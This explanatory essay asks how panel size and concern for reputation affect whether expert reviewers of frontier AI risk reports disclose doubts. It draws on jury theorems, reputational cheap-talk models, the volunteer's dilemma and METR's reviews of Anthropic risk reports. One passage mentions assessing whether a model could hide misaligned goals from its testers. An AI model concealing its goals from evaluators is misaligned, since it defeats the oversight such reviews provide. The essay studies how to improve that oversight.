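# How many experts should review AI risk evidence: panel size, reputation and the disclosure of concerns

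## What an expert panel is for, and why members hold back

An expert panel is a group of specialists who review evidence and advise someone else, such as a regulator deciding on a drug or a company about to release a product. Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to present their evidence about danger in risk reports. A risk report describes what a model can do, what safeguards it has, and why the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable. Because much of that evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to examine it and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. This practice is still new. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested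 models through external interfaces and have seen little of what goes on inside the companies.

A panel has two advantages over a single reviewer. Its members' mistakes may cancel out when they vote, and together they may notice problems that one reader would miss. The second advantage depends on members reporting the problems they notice.

### One member and one doubtful test

Suppose a developer gives a five-member panel a risk report of several hundred pages. The main conclusion, that the model cannot do dangerous work unaided, rests largely on one test. One member suspects that the developer gave the model too little time and too few tools in that test, so the score understates what the model can do. The developer may have addressed this in an annex, or she may have misread the set-up. She has a *concern*, which is a specific reason to think that the evidence, or the conclusion drawn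 from it, is wrong or incomplete. *Disclosure* means telling the panel, or whoever it advises, about the concern.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar case. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the developer Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. On the crucial question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR thought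 that employees might feel more pressure to play down risk in such a conversation than on a form, though it had no reason to expect strong pressure in this case and had received only summaries.

If the member in the invented case speaks, she may be wrong in front of her peers and so damage her *reputation for competence*, meaning what others believe about how good her judgement is. Economists have modelled this worry for decades. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) summarises a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which an expert receives a private signal and sends a message to an evaluator, who later learns the truth and revises his opinion of the expert's ability. If the evaluator takes the message at face value, the expert gains by misreporting. Once the evaluator allows for this, the expert can at best convey the direction of her information but not its strength. In the invented case,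 the panel might learn that the member has doubts but not whether they are slight or grave.

She may also lose work. Researchers who probe models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Evaluation often depends on privileged access, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, and a developer can give that access, or the next contract, to someone more agreeable. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Finally, colleagues or journalists may call her alarmist, and the label can stick even if the developer later reruns the test and the score goes up.

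Silence also does harm, but mostly to other people. When a member keeps quiet about a bad test, the panel endorses the conclusion it supports, and the developer releases the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. The member suffers too if the model does harm and people remember that she backed it. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) includes such a blame penalty in a model of panels that approve or reject innovations. Its example is the US drug regulator's advisory committees, whose members may vote for a drug that later kills some of its users. Because the penalty depends on how a member votes, she can escape it by voting against approval and keeping her reasons to herself. Fear of blame may therefore make a panel more cautious without making it more informative.

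Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member who publicly raises a suspected flaw gains 1 unit of professional standing if she is right and loses 2 if she is wrong. Either way, she loses 1 for annoying the developer. If she keeps quiet and the flaw later comes to light, she loses 2. If q is the probability that her suspicion is correct, speaking is worth q − 2(1 − q) − 1, and silence is worth −2q. She does better by speaking only if q exceeds 60%. Without the developer's annoyance, the threshold drops to 40%. The people who rely on the panel would presumably want to hear of even a 10% chance that the key test is flawed, since rerunning it is a small burden compared with a mistaken release. A sensible, fairly public-spirited expert might therefore keep quiet about concerns that are likely enough to be useful to them but fall below her own threshold for speaking.

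### Concerns, votes and conclusions

A panel produces disclosed concerns, votes and a published conclusion. It can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose the doubting member says nothing, all five members vote to accept the risk report, and the AI model does turn out to be harmless. The votes and the conclusion were correct, but nobody criticised the flawed test, and the developer uses it again in its next risk report, on a stronger model. Or suppose she speaks and her colleagues agree that the test is weak, but they leave the point out of their public statement because they want to appear united. Valsecchi reports that Visser and Swank found this united front in a theoretical model of panels whose members care about their reputations, and that this concern may also distort the panel's decision.

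METR's reviewers kept these outputs separate. For each major claim, they judged the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether they agreed. They agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Their agreement relied on outside evidence, including METR's own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A yes-or-no vote would have recorded their agreement but not their objection. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk of harmful actions by the model itself, similarly accepts the overall conclusion but expresses uncertainty about one of the four claims supporting it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers.

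A concern can matter without changing the verdict. In its original review of the research-automation section, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated review without changing its view of the overall risk. A vote or statement is *pivotal* if it changes what a panel decides. This objection was not pivotal, but it stood to improve the public record. Because METR published one joint verdict, these reviews show how the outputs can differ but do not measure how the number of reviewers affects what each is willing to say.

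### Condorcet's case for large panels

The classical argument for appointing more experts is about majority voting, and the French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a modern statement. A group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong does not change the odds that another is. Under those conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger odd-numbered group than in a smaller one, and the probability that it is right approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

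If each member of a three-person panel is independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. A majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number of members n, each right with probability p, the probability that a majority is right is the sum of C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k above n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right.

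| Members | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

The gains shrink as the panel grows. Going from one member to three adds 8.4 percentage points, about as much as going from five to eleven. The right-hand column matters more for the running case. When members are more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An understated test score could put a whole panel in that position, even if its members are excellent judges in general.

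Real panels face a mixture of questions. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in a 2018 abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), suppose that most questions are easy and a few are surprisingly hard, with most of the group wrong on the hard ones. Their title gives the result that smaller crowds can outperform both larger crowds and individuals. For example, if four questions in five are easy, with each member right 90% of the time, and the fifth is misleading, with each member right 20% of the time, then one member is right 76.0% of the time overall, a majority of five 80.5%, and a majority of eleven 80.2%. On these figures, adding six members to a panel of five brings no improvement and reduces accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

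The theorem is also limited to counting votes, though people sometimes expect it to cover more. A panel of eleven could reach its 92.2% without anyone mentioning why the test was doubtful.

### Which assumptions panel design puts in doubt

Gerling, Grüner and colleagues (2003), in *Information Acquisition and Decision Making in Committees*, list four conditions in Condorcet's set-up besides independence and equal competence: members always reveal what they have learned, learn it without effort or expense, share the single aim of a correct decision, and do not exchange views before voting. Each choice a panel's organiser makes makes at least one of these six conditions harder to meet.

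| Choice of design | Assumption in doubt | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whose opinion members care about | Everyone wants only a correct decision | A member also wants to look competent or keep a client |
| How many members to appoint | Members reveal what they know, learn it at no cost, and are equally competent | Each leaves the speaking or the reading to someone else, or the later appointees know less |
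| What evidence each member sees | Members err independently | One faulty result misleads everyone who relies on it |
| What the panel keeps confidential and what it publishes | Members report honestly | Members adjust what they say to whoever will read it |
| How the chair runs the meeting | Members do not exchange views before voting | Early speakers sway later ones, though discussion can also correct errors |

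Equal competence is the easiest of these to check with arithmetic. If one specialist who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, and all three votes count equally, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. The organiser would do better to ask the specialist alone, but that requires knowing who the specialist is, which is often the hard part.

Panel members are not independent whenever they rely on a *shared source*, meaning a document, dataset or test result in which a single error misleads them all. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels rely on shared sources.

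Honest voting can break down even when nobody cares about reputation. Suppose the five-member panel can approve the risk report only by a unanimous vote. Before anyone reads it, the report is as likely to be sound as unsound, and each member's own reading is right 70% of the time. The doubting member reads it as unsound. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other four approve, so she reasons as if they had. If those four are voting according to their own readings, there are four favourable readings against one unfavourable, and the odds that the report is sound are (0.7/0.3)³, about 13 to 1. She votes to approve. But if every member reasons this way, the approvals no longer reflect anyone's reading. Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed the equivalent problem for juries that must be unanimous to convict. Gerling and colleagues explain that when jurors reason this way, the chance of convicting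 an innocent person stays above zero however large the jury.

How seriously to take this is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that voters may be unable or unwilling to calculate in this way, or may simply value being sincere. Coughlan, whose work Gerling and colleagues also cover, found that unanimity does better than majority rule if jurors tell one another what they know before they vote. In the running case, the member would tell her four colleagues about the test's short time limit and missing tools so that they could look for themselves. They might discover that all four favourable readings relied on that one score. But concern for her reputation and future contracts discourages her from speaking.

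Adding an expert to a panel can reduce what the panel reveals. The new member may spot a flaw, but she is also one more person the others could be wrong in front of, and one more who might raise a point in their place. In *On the drawbacks of large committees*, Hahn (2017) analyses a panel of experts who care about their careers. Each may come across an argument without being sure that it is sound, and must decide whether to announce it or stay silent. Hahn shows that because two experts may come across the same argument, experts become more reluctant to speak as the panel grows. This effect can be strong enough to make a small panel the best choice. Condorcet's jury theorem does not account for it, because the theorem assumes that every member reports an opinion.

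## Identifying whose opinion the members care about

The doubting member has several audiences. Her four colleagues will hear what she says in the meeting. The developer will decide whether to invite her again, and regulators, journalists, other clients and fellow scientists may form an opinion of her from what they learn about the panel. Her *peer reputation* is her standing with the other members, and her *external reputation* is her standing with people outside the panel. An organiser can list these audiences for each candidate before appointing anyone. An academic with a permanent post may care mostly about what other academics think, whereas a consultant who depends on evaluation contracts has to consider what clients think.

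The organiser should also ask whether each audience will ever find out who was right. If the developer reruns the test with more time and better tools, anyone who sees the new score can compare it with what the member said. If the developer adds safeguards or postpones the release instead, perhaps nobody will learn whether the original report was adequate. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) shows in a model that this affects advice. In the model, a decision-maker may cancel a reform an expert has recommended if she receives bad news in the meantime, and she then cannot tell whether it would have worked. Because she may cancel it, less well-informed experts recommend the reform more often.

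### An audience that will learn the truth

The standard model of reputation and advice comes from Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006). Cheap talk is the economists' term for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. In the model, an evaluator judges an expert's ability by comparing her message with the truth, and she cares only about his opinion of her ability. Their *Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk* (2004) specifies that her private signal is more informative if she is able, but that she does not know how able she is.

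Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all experts are strong and read a risk report correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are weak and read it correctly 60% of the time. An expert who does not know which kind she is expects to be right 75% of the time. Before anyone reads the report, everyone thinks it 80% likely to be sound. The member reads it as unsound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it really is unsound is now

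0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%.

If the evaluator assumes that her message reports her true reading and it proves right, he will put the chance that she is strong at 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75, or 60%. If it proves wrong, he will put that chance at 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.25, or 20%. Calling the report unsound therefore gives her an expected reputation of 0.43 × 60% + 0.57 × 20%, or about 37%, while calling it sound gives her about 43%. Her expected reputation is higher if she hides her reading, even though that reading has raised the chance of a flaw from 20% to 43%.

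Her incentive depends on how strongly everyone expects the report to be sound. If they had thought it 70% likely, a flaw would have been 56% likely given her reading, and honesty would have given her 42.5%, against 37.5% for going along. With these figures, her incentive switches from honesty to going along at 75%, the accuracy of an average expert.

The evaluator can work this out too. If he knows that she would call the report sound whatever she had read, he learns nothing from hearing her say so and leaves his opinion of her at 50%. Experts as a group gain no reputation from this behaviour, and the evaluator loses their information. The earlier result that an expert can convey only the direction of her information comes from Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (1999). A form that asked panel members to grade their doubts from one to ten might then yield little more than a yes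 or a no. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), forecasters whose market expects honesty similarly shade their forecasts towards the average everyone held beforehand.

An expert may also leave out conditions. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies 2022) models an expert who can tell a client to act, or to act only if some condition holds. The condition predicts well if the expert is competent and not at all if he is incompetent, so stating it improves the advice but also gives the client a way to judge him. With one set of Davies's parameter values, a client who initially thinks the expert is 25% likely to be competent raises that estimate to 37.5% if the conditional advice proves right and lowers it to about 6% if it proves wrong. Unconditional advice leaves the estimate at 25%. An expert who would lose more from the fall than he would gain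 from the rise will omit the condition if he cares enough about his reputation. In the running case, the member might accept the risk report without conditions even though she thinks acceptance should depend on a longer test.

In laboratory experiments, people report more honestly than these models predict. Meloso and colleagues (2023) found in *Looking into Crystal Balls* that a large fraction of reports were truthful even when misreporting would have benefited the sender. Evaluators also overreacted to accuracy, apparently mistaking it for truthfulness, which weakened the incentive to misreport. That incentive still had some of the predicted effect. Renes and Visser (2024), who review the experiment in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, report that senders were truthful more often when the state was more uncertain. This suggests that members of an AI panel would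 be less truthful if they met after months of reassuring publicity about a model, when its safety seems less uncertain.

### Outsiders who see only the decision

Many audiences never learn the truth or hear the discussion. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, ask what these audiences can infer from the decision alone. In their basic model, two members decide whether to approve a project that would lose a little on average, so approval is the unconventional choice. An able member always judges the project correctly, while a less able one does no better than a coin toss. Two able members therefore always agree, so a disagreement shows that at least one member is less able.

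Given this, the panel should approve only if both readings are favourable. Outsiders who see an approval then know that the members agreed, but after a rejection they cannot tell whether the members agreed that the project was bad or were split. If π is the prior probability that a member is able, outsiders revise this to π(1 + π)/(1 + π²) after an approval and to π(3 − π)/(3 − π²) after a rejection. When π is two thirds, the revised probabilities are 77% and 61%.

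Suppose the members are split. The public would be better off with a rejection, but both members would look better after an approval. If they care enough about their external reputation, they approve some split cases. Whatever they decide, they also have a reason to hide the split afterwards. Visser and Swank cite a count by Chappell and colleagues in which dissents made up only 8% of votes on policy directives at the US central bank's interest-rate committee between 1966 and 1996. This low rate fits the model, but it could also mean that discussion had settled the disagreements.

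In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the expert leans towards the expected answer because the evaluator will check it. But in Visser and Swank's model nobody checks, and panel members favour the unexpected decision because it seems to need more agreement and so looks impressive. If everyone expects a panel to accept a risk report, a split panel that cared about the press might therefore reject it too readily and not disclose the split.

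*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005), the working-paper version, extends the model to larger panels. Members have the same wish to present a united front at any panel size, but the pull towards the unconventional decision depends on how many favourable readings an approval ought to require. If three favourable readings out of five are enough, approvals and rejections reflect the same average amount of agreement, so neither makes the members look better and the pull disappears. It returns if approval ought to require four or five. Larger panels are more exposed to it in one respect, because the same prior scepticism about a project is more likely to call for more than a bare majority.

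A larger panel is also more likely to include members who care about their reputations to different degrees. Suppose two members of a five-member panel care little about reputation and three care a great deal. If approval must be unanimous, the two decide the outcome because they are the hardest to persuade. The other three always claim to have favourable readings, so everyone ignores them and the panel in effect decides on two readings. If three votes are enough, the three who care about reputation share their readings honestly with one another, while the other two overstate their doubts and lose their influence. The panel then uses three honest readings, but the members deciding are the ones most inclined to approve for the sake of appearances.

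Renes and Visser tested the two-member version in a laboratory with 282 participants, mostly economics and business students. Half played panel members and half played evaluators, who saw each panel's decision and rated how likely its members were to have received high-quality information. In some sessions a member's pay rose with these ratings. The theory predicted that panels in those sessions would approve about a third of the split cases, and that panels whose pay did not depend on ratings would approve none. But both kinds of panel approved split cases equally often. Evaluators did give higher ratings after approvals, as the theory had predicted.

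In some sessions, members could also tell evaluators how confident they were in the decision. In theory, members who wanted high ratings would all say whatever sounded best, but about half varied their statements with their private signals, and evaluators took the statements into account. This suggests that the united front is less complete than the theory implies. However, anonymous students playing for about twenty euros have less to lose than consultants whose names appear on a report, so the effects on real panels could be stronger.

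### Colleagues who compare notes

Fellow members know much more than outsiders because they hear what each person thinks. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees as Active Audiences*, add a concern for reputation among fellow members to their earlier model and let members choose how hard to prepare. Nobody learns the truth, so members judge one another by comparing their opinions. Those who read the evidence better are more likely to reach the correct answer, and so to agree with one another. When neither answer seems more likely beforehand, agreement raises the reputation of both members and disagreement lowers it.

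This gives each member a reason to prepare, and the reason is stronger when her colleagues are well prepared, since agreeing with a careful reader is more flattering and contradicting one is more embarrassing. In the model without reputations, each member instead prepares less when she expects the others to do the work. In a numerical example with two members, an able member who cares only about the decision prepares enough to be right 78% of the time, but the two together would do best if she prepared enough to be right 86.5% of the time. Concern for reputation can close this gap. If it is too strong, members work harder than the decision justifies and may prefer not to serve. Low standards can also persist, because a member who expects her colleagues to arrive unprepared has less to fear from doing the same.

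The effect of panel size depends on whose opinion the members care about. In a very large panel, one member's reading of the evidence has almost no influence on the decision, so outsiders learn nothing about her from the decision, and concern for her reputation with them gives her no reason to prepare. Her colleagues can still compare her reading with everyone else's, and more comparisons let them judge her ability more accurately. Members who care about their colleagues' opinion therefore have more reason to prepare as the panel grows. Both results remain in the published version, *Committees as active audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2023), and they are the main argument against assuming that a small panel is always better.

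Peer reputation can also discourage candour when one answer is much more likely beforehand. With the earlier numbers, assume that the member cares only about what her colleagues think, nobody will learn the truth, and everyone else reports honestly. If she has one colleague and the report is 70% likely to be sound, telling him that she reads it as unsound gives her an expected reputation of 42.5%, while calling it sound gives her about 53%. If he disagrees with her, the prior supports his reading. With a great many honest colleagues, their combined readings would reveal the truth, and she would be back in the case where honesty is better for her reputation up to a prior of 75%. The same calculation for a five-member panel gives a threshold between those for one colleague and for a great many.

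| Honest colleagues | Highest prior probability of soundness at which she gains by reporting "unsound" |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 56% |
| 4 | about 65% |
| Very many | 75% |

A larger panel helps but doesn't solve the problem. If everyone starts out 90% sure that the model is safe, she keeps quiet however large the panel is. The calculation also assumes that her colleagues make errors independently. In the running case, all four may have relied on the same understated test score, and the only member who read the evidence correctly would then look incompetent because the others had all made the same mistake.

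Another reason to be cautious about applying Swank and Visser's result to disclosure is that each member in their model reports an overall reading. In Hahn's model, where larger panels make people more reluctant to speak, experts may say nothing and leave a point to someone else. If an organiser asks every member for a verdict, the panel is closer to Swank and Visser's model. If the organiser asks whether anybody has anything to add, it is closer to Hahn's.

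Field evidence on peer reputation comes from Italy, where five-member panels decide which academics qualify for promotion. The education ministry draws the members at random from eligible volunteers, so chance determines who serves with a prominent researcher. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, use this lottery to study more than 680 panels and about 300,000 written evaluations. When a member's colleagues had publication records one standard deviation stronger than expected, she wrote longer and more lexically complex evaluations, by about 7% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, and length is only a rough measure of effort, but the direction supports Swank and Visser, because members who left the work to prominent colleagues would have written shorter evaluations.

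Members also moved towards the stars' standards, which were stricter and gave more weight to the impact of publications than to their number. The panels seem to have chosen better as a result. From a baseline of 17%, the share of successful candidates for associate professor who became full professors within ten years rose by about one percentage point when an average member was replaced with one whose record was one standard deviation stronger. The same convergence could do harm in an AI panel. If the most famous member considers the autonomy test adequate, the others may adopt her standard. The study doesn't show whether the Italian evaluators were persuaded by the stars or deferred to them.

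Serving on a panel reduced a researcher's own output by about 20% of a normal year's publications, spread over several years, and members with stronger records were less likely to volunteer again. Because every panel had five members, the study does not show whether peer reputation matters more on larger panels. The ministry also published individual votes and evaluations, so outsiders could judge members too, and members may have made some of the extra effort with outsiders in mind.

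### Members who want to outrank one another

Peer reputation has a different effect when members care about their rank. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, model two experts who advise the same decision-maker at the same time. Each expert is either wise (always right) or ordinary (right more often than not) and knows her own type. The decision-maker knows only that one of them has the better reputation, and may or may not learn the truth afterwards. An ordinary expert cares how she compares with the other expert.

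Suppose the decision-maker thinks the better-known expert is 90% likely to be wise and the other 50% likely, and that ordinary experts are right 60% of the time. He never learns the truth and assumes that both experts say what they believe. If they agree, his estimates rise to 93% and 62%. If they disagree, his estimates fall to 80% and 9%, because he thinks the less-known expert is probably the one who is wrong. The better-known expert therefore leads by 71 points if they disagree, compared with 31 if they agree. If she knows that she is ordinary, she can raise the chance of disagreement from 44% to 56% by stating the opposite of what she believes.

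Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez show that a sufficiently strong advantage can lead an ordinary expert to contradict her own signal every time. This happens only when reputations are unequal and the chance that the truth will come out is fairly low. Experts of similar standing have no such incentive, which is consistent with Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that comparing equals does not change their behaviour when the evaluator always learns the truth. The mechanism is supported by historical anecdotes but has not been tested, and it requires calculated dishonesty, which the laboratory results above make less plausible. Still, both conditions are met when a panel seats a celebrated professor beside a little-known model tester to consider a question that may never be settled. The tester may be the one who has noticed the short time limit. The organiser has to weigh this risk against the extra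 preparation that the professor's presence seems to encourage.

### The doubting member's audiences

The doubting member may face conflicting pressures. For instance, good preparation impresses her colleagues, but a developer who wants a quick approval may not welcome what she finds. Her likely behaviour depends on whose opinion she cares about most.

| Audience she cares about most | What this audience learns | Likely distortion in the running case |
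|---|---|---|
| Specialists who will see a rerun of the test | Her statement and, later, the truth | She calls the report sound if nearly everyone expects it to be, or drops the condition that the developer should run a longer test |
| Press and public | Only the panel's verdict | She helps to hide a split, and may favour the verdict that seems to need more agreement |
| Her four colleagues | Her reading and how well she has prepared | She studies the test closely, but keeps her doubt to herself if the others seem sure that the model is safe |
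| People who rank her against a less-known member | Both members' statements, but perhaps never the truth | If she is the better known, she may dispute the other member's correct reading to protect her lead |
| The developer, as a future client | Whether she caused difficulty | She softens or withholds her criticism, even if she expects the rerun to prove her right |

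## Choosing the number of members: who will speak

Whichever audience the doubting member has in mind, she can hope that a colleague will mention the short time limit first. The panel would then hear about the problem without her risking anything. A larger panel makes this more likely because it raises the chance of *duplicate findings*, which are concerns that more than one member notices.

In Hahn's 2017 model, experts become more reluctant to speak as the panel grows. Unlike earlier work on experts' careers, the model allows for duplicate findings. It treats arguments as verifiable information, which in economics usually means that an expert can withhold an argument but cannot make one up. In an earlier version, *On the Optimal Size of Committees of Experts* (Hahn 2012), experts compete for the opportunity to announce an argument, so being first presumably earns some credit. Hahn also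 concludes there that a small panel may be better than a single expert. In 2012 Hahn found the reluctance strong enough to make small panels best, while in 2017 Hahn makes the slightly weaker claim that it can be strong enough.

This does not establish how many members an organiser should choose. The best panel size presumably depends on how often members notice the same things and on how much they lose by speaking. A simpler game makes both quantities explicit.

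### An illustration based on the volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits the whole group. Each player would rather volunteer than see nobody do it, but would most like someone else to. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gives an expert panel as one example, since its members may rely on whichever colleague pays the most attention.

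Suppose each player gets 1 if anyone volunteers and 0 if nobody does, and a volunteer loses c, ending up with 1 − c. When n players all reason alike and cannot agree in advance who will act, each volunteers with probability 1 − c^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody volunteers is c^(n/(n−1)). Guha works this out for c = 0.1. Each player volunteers 90% of the time in a pair, 44% in a group of five and 23% in a group of ten, and the chance that at least one volunteers falls from 99% to 94% and then 92%. *Let George Do It* recounts a similar claim by the economist Mancur Olson, who concluded in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of anything their members share.

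In Diekmann's game, everyone knows what needs doing, but a panel member can report only what she has noticed. The calculation below adds this limit to the game. It is an illustration separate from Hahn's model, in which experts act out of concern for their careers.

Suppose that the risk report contains a real flaw and that each member notices it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A member who discloses the flaw suffers a loss equal to 0.2 times the benefit each member gets from disclosure, perhaps through an awkward meeting or a lower chance of the next contract. Members decide whether to speak without knowing who else has noticed the flaw, and one disclosure is enough to give everyone the benefit.

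A member who has noticed the flaw gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if she speaks. If she stays silent, she gets, on average, the chance that someone else speaks. So she does better by speaking when the chance that nobody else will speak is above 0.2. If all her colleagues report whatever they notice, that chance is 0.7^(n−1), where n is the number of members. It is 0.24 on a panel of five, so she speaks, but only 0.17 on a panel of six, so she stays silent.

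But the members of a six-person panel can't all rely on the others to speak, because a member who has noticed the flaw would want to speak if nobody else were going to. When all members behave alike, the only stable outcome is that each member who notices the flaw speaks some of the time, with probability r. She has no reason to prefer speaking to silence when the chance that none of the others speaks is exactly 0.2, so (1 − 0.3r)^(n−1) = 0.2. For a panel of six, r is about 92%. The chance that nobody speaks is (1 − 0.3r)^n, which equals 0.2^(n/(n−1)), or 14.5% for six members.

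| Members | Someone notices the flaw | A member who notices it speaks | Someone discloses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 100% | 66% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| 6 | 88% | 92% | 85.5% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 45% | 83% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 13% | 81% |

Disclosure is most likely with six members. Adding more members makes it more likely that someone notices the flaw but slightly less likely that anyone reports it. On a panel of twelve, there is a 16% chance that at least one member notices the flaw and nobody reports it. If all twelve reported whatever they noticed, the chance of disclosure would be 98.6%.

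Increasing a panel from six members to forty lowers the chance of disclosure by less than five percentage points, while cutting it from six to three lowers the chance by about twenty. With these numbers, an organiser who is unsure of the best size should worry more about appointing too few members than too many.

### Changing the cost and the chance of noticing

The next table varies one assumption at a time. In the second to fourth columns, the cost of speaking varies and each member has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw. In the last two columns, the chance of noticing varies and the cost is 0.2. Every row except the last gives the chance of disclosure.

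| Members | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.5 | Cost 0.8 | 10% chance of noticing | 60% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 65% | 28% | 27% | 91% |
| 6 | 88% | 56% | 23% | 47% | 85.5% |
| 12 | 96% | 53% | 22% | 72% | 83% |
| 40 | 95% | 51% | 20% | 81% | 81% |
| Best size | 10 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 3 |

A large panel works well when members lose little by speaking. Reducing that loss from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the chance of disclosure by 13 percentage points on a panel of twelve, but by only about 3 on a panel of six. An organiser who needs many members for other reasons therefore gains more from making it easier to speak than one with a small panel does. When the loss is 0.8, a pair of reviewers discloses the flaw 36% of the time, which is more often than a single reviewer, and a single reviewer discloses it more often than a panel of three. This resembles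 Hahn's finding that a small panel can be better than both a large one and a single expert.

So far the cost of speaking up has been the same at every panel size, but it may rise with size if a larger audience makes a mistake more embarrassing. If it is 0.2 on a panel of six and 0.5 on a panel of twelve, doubling the panel lowers the chance of disclosure from 85.5% to 53%, a much steeper fall than in the first table.

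The doubting member is also unsure that she is right. If everyone thinks a concern like hers has a 40% chance of being correct, and an incorrect concern has no value, disclosure is worth only 40% as much on average. The original cost of 0.2 is then half the value of disclosure, and the best panel has three members instead of six, assuming that members notice correct and incorrect concerns equally often. Members of a large panel are therefore most likely to leave a concern for someone else to raise when it is tentative.

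Past a certain panel size, making the flaw easier to notice doesn't make disclosure more likely. On a panel of twelve, the chance of disclosure is 83% whether each member has a 30% or a 60% chance of noticing the flaw. When noticing is twice as likely, those who notice speak half as often, because each expects more colleagues to have noticed it too. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a related result by Archetti that, above a certain group size, making one member less vigilant can lead others to volunteer more often.

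A real risk report may contain both obvious and obscure flaws, which complicates the choice of panel size. With a cost of 0.2, going from six members to twelve makes disclosure about 3 percentage points less likely for a flaw that 60% of members would notice, but 25 points more likely for one that only 10% would notice. An organiser who worries mainly about obscure flaws has good reason to prefer the larger panel, even though its members hold back more.

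Adding a member can also make disclosure more likely. Suppose that only someone who has run similar tests would realise that the time limit was too short, and that nobody on the panel has run any. Then nobody can disclose the flaw, whether the panel has five members or fifty. Appointing one specialist who would notice it 30% of the time raises the chance of disclosure from zero to 30%, because she has nobody to leave it to and so speaks whenever she notices it.

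For this to work, the specialist has to know that she is the only one who could notice the flaw. If she thinks she is one of twelve members equally likely to see it, she will speak only 45% of the time, and the chance of disclosure falls to 14%. An organiser can guard against this by telling members what expertise each of them brings, because they can't tell from the panel's size alone how many of them could notice a particular flaw.

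The calculation assumes that one member's report is enough, but a panel may ignore a concern that only one member raises. If all members report everything they notice, a panel of five has an 83% chance that at least one member mentions the flaw but only a 47% chance that two or more do. With twelve members, the chance that two or more mention it is 91%. Duplicate findings are therefore useful as confirmation, provided that members report them to the panel.

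### Experiments on group size

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises experiments showing that each person volunteers less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. The experiments typically do not support the theory's other prediction, that larger groups are less likely to have any volunteer at all.

In 1968, the psychologists Darley and Latané let subjects overhear what sounded like an epileptic fit and measured how the chance of reporting it changed with the number of other people the subject believed had heard it. According to Guha, the results imply a 99% chance that somebody in a group of five would have helped. Guha also describes volunteer's dilemma experiments by Franzen in which groups of more than nine people always had a volunteer. In later experiments by Goeree and colleagues, once groups were large enough, the chance that nobody volunteered fell as group size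 increased, sometimes to zero.

In the low-cost condition of an experiment by Healy and Pate, which corresponds to a cost of 0.25, people in pairs volunteered much less often than the theory predicts. The predicted rates are 75% in pairs and 24% in groups of six, but Guha reports actual rates of 51% and 26%. If participants chose independently, the chance of at least one volunteer rose from about 76% in pairs to 83% in groups of six, whereas the theory predicted a fall from 94% to 81%. Two reviewers appointed because each will feel responsible may therefore speak less often than the theory implies.

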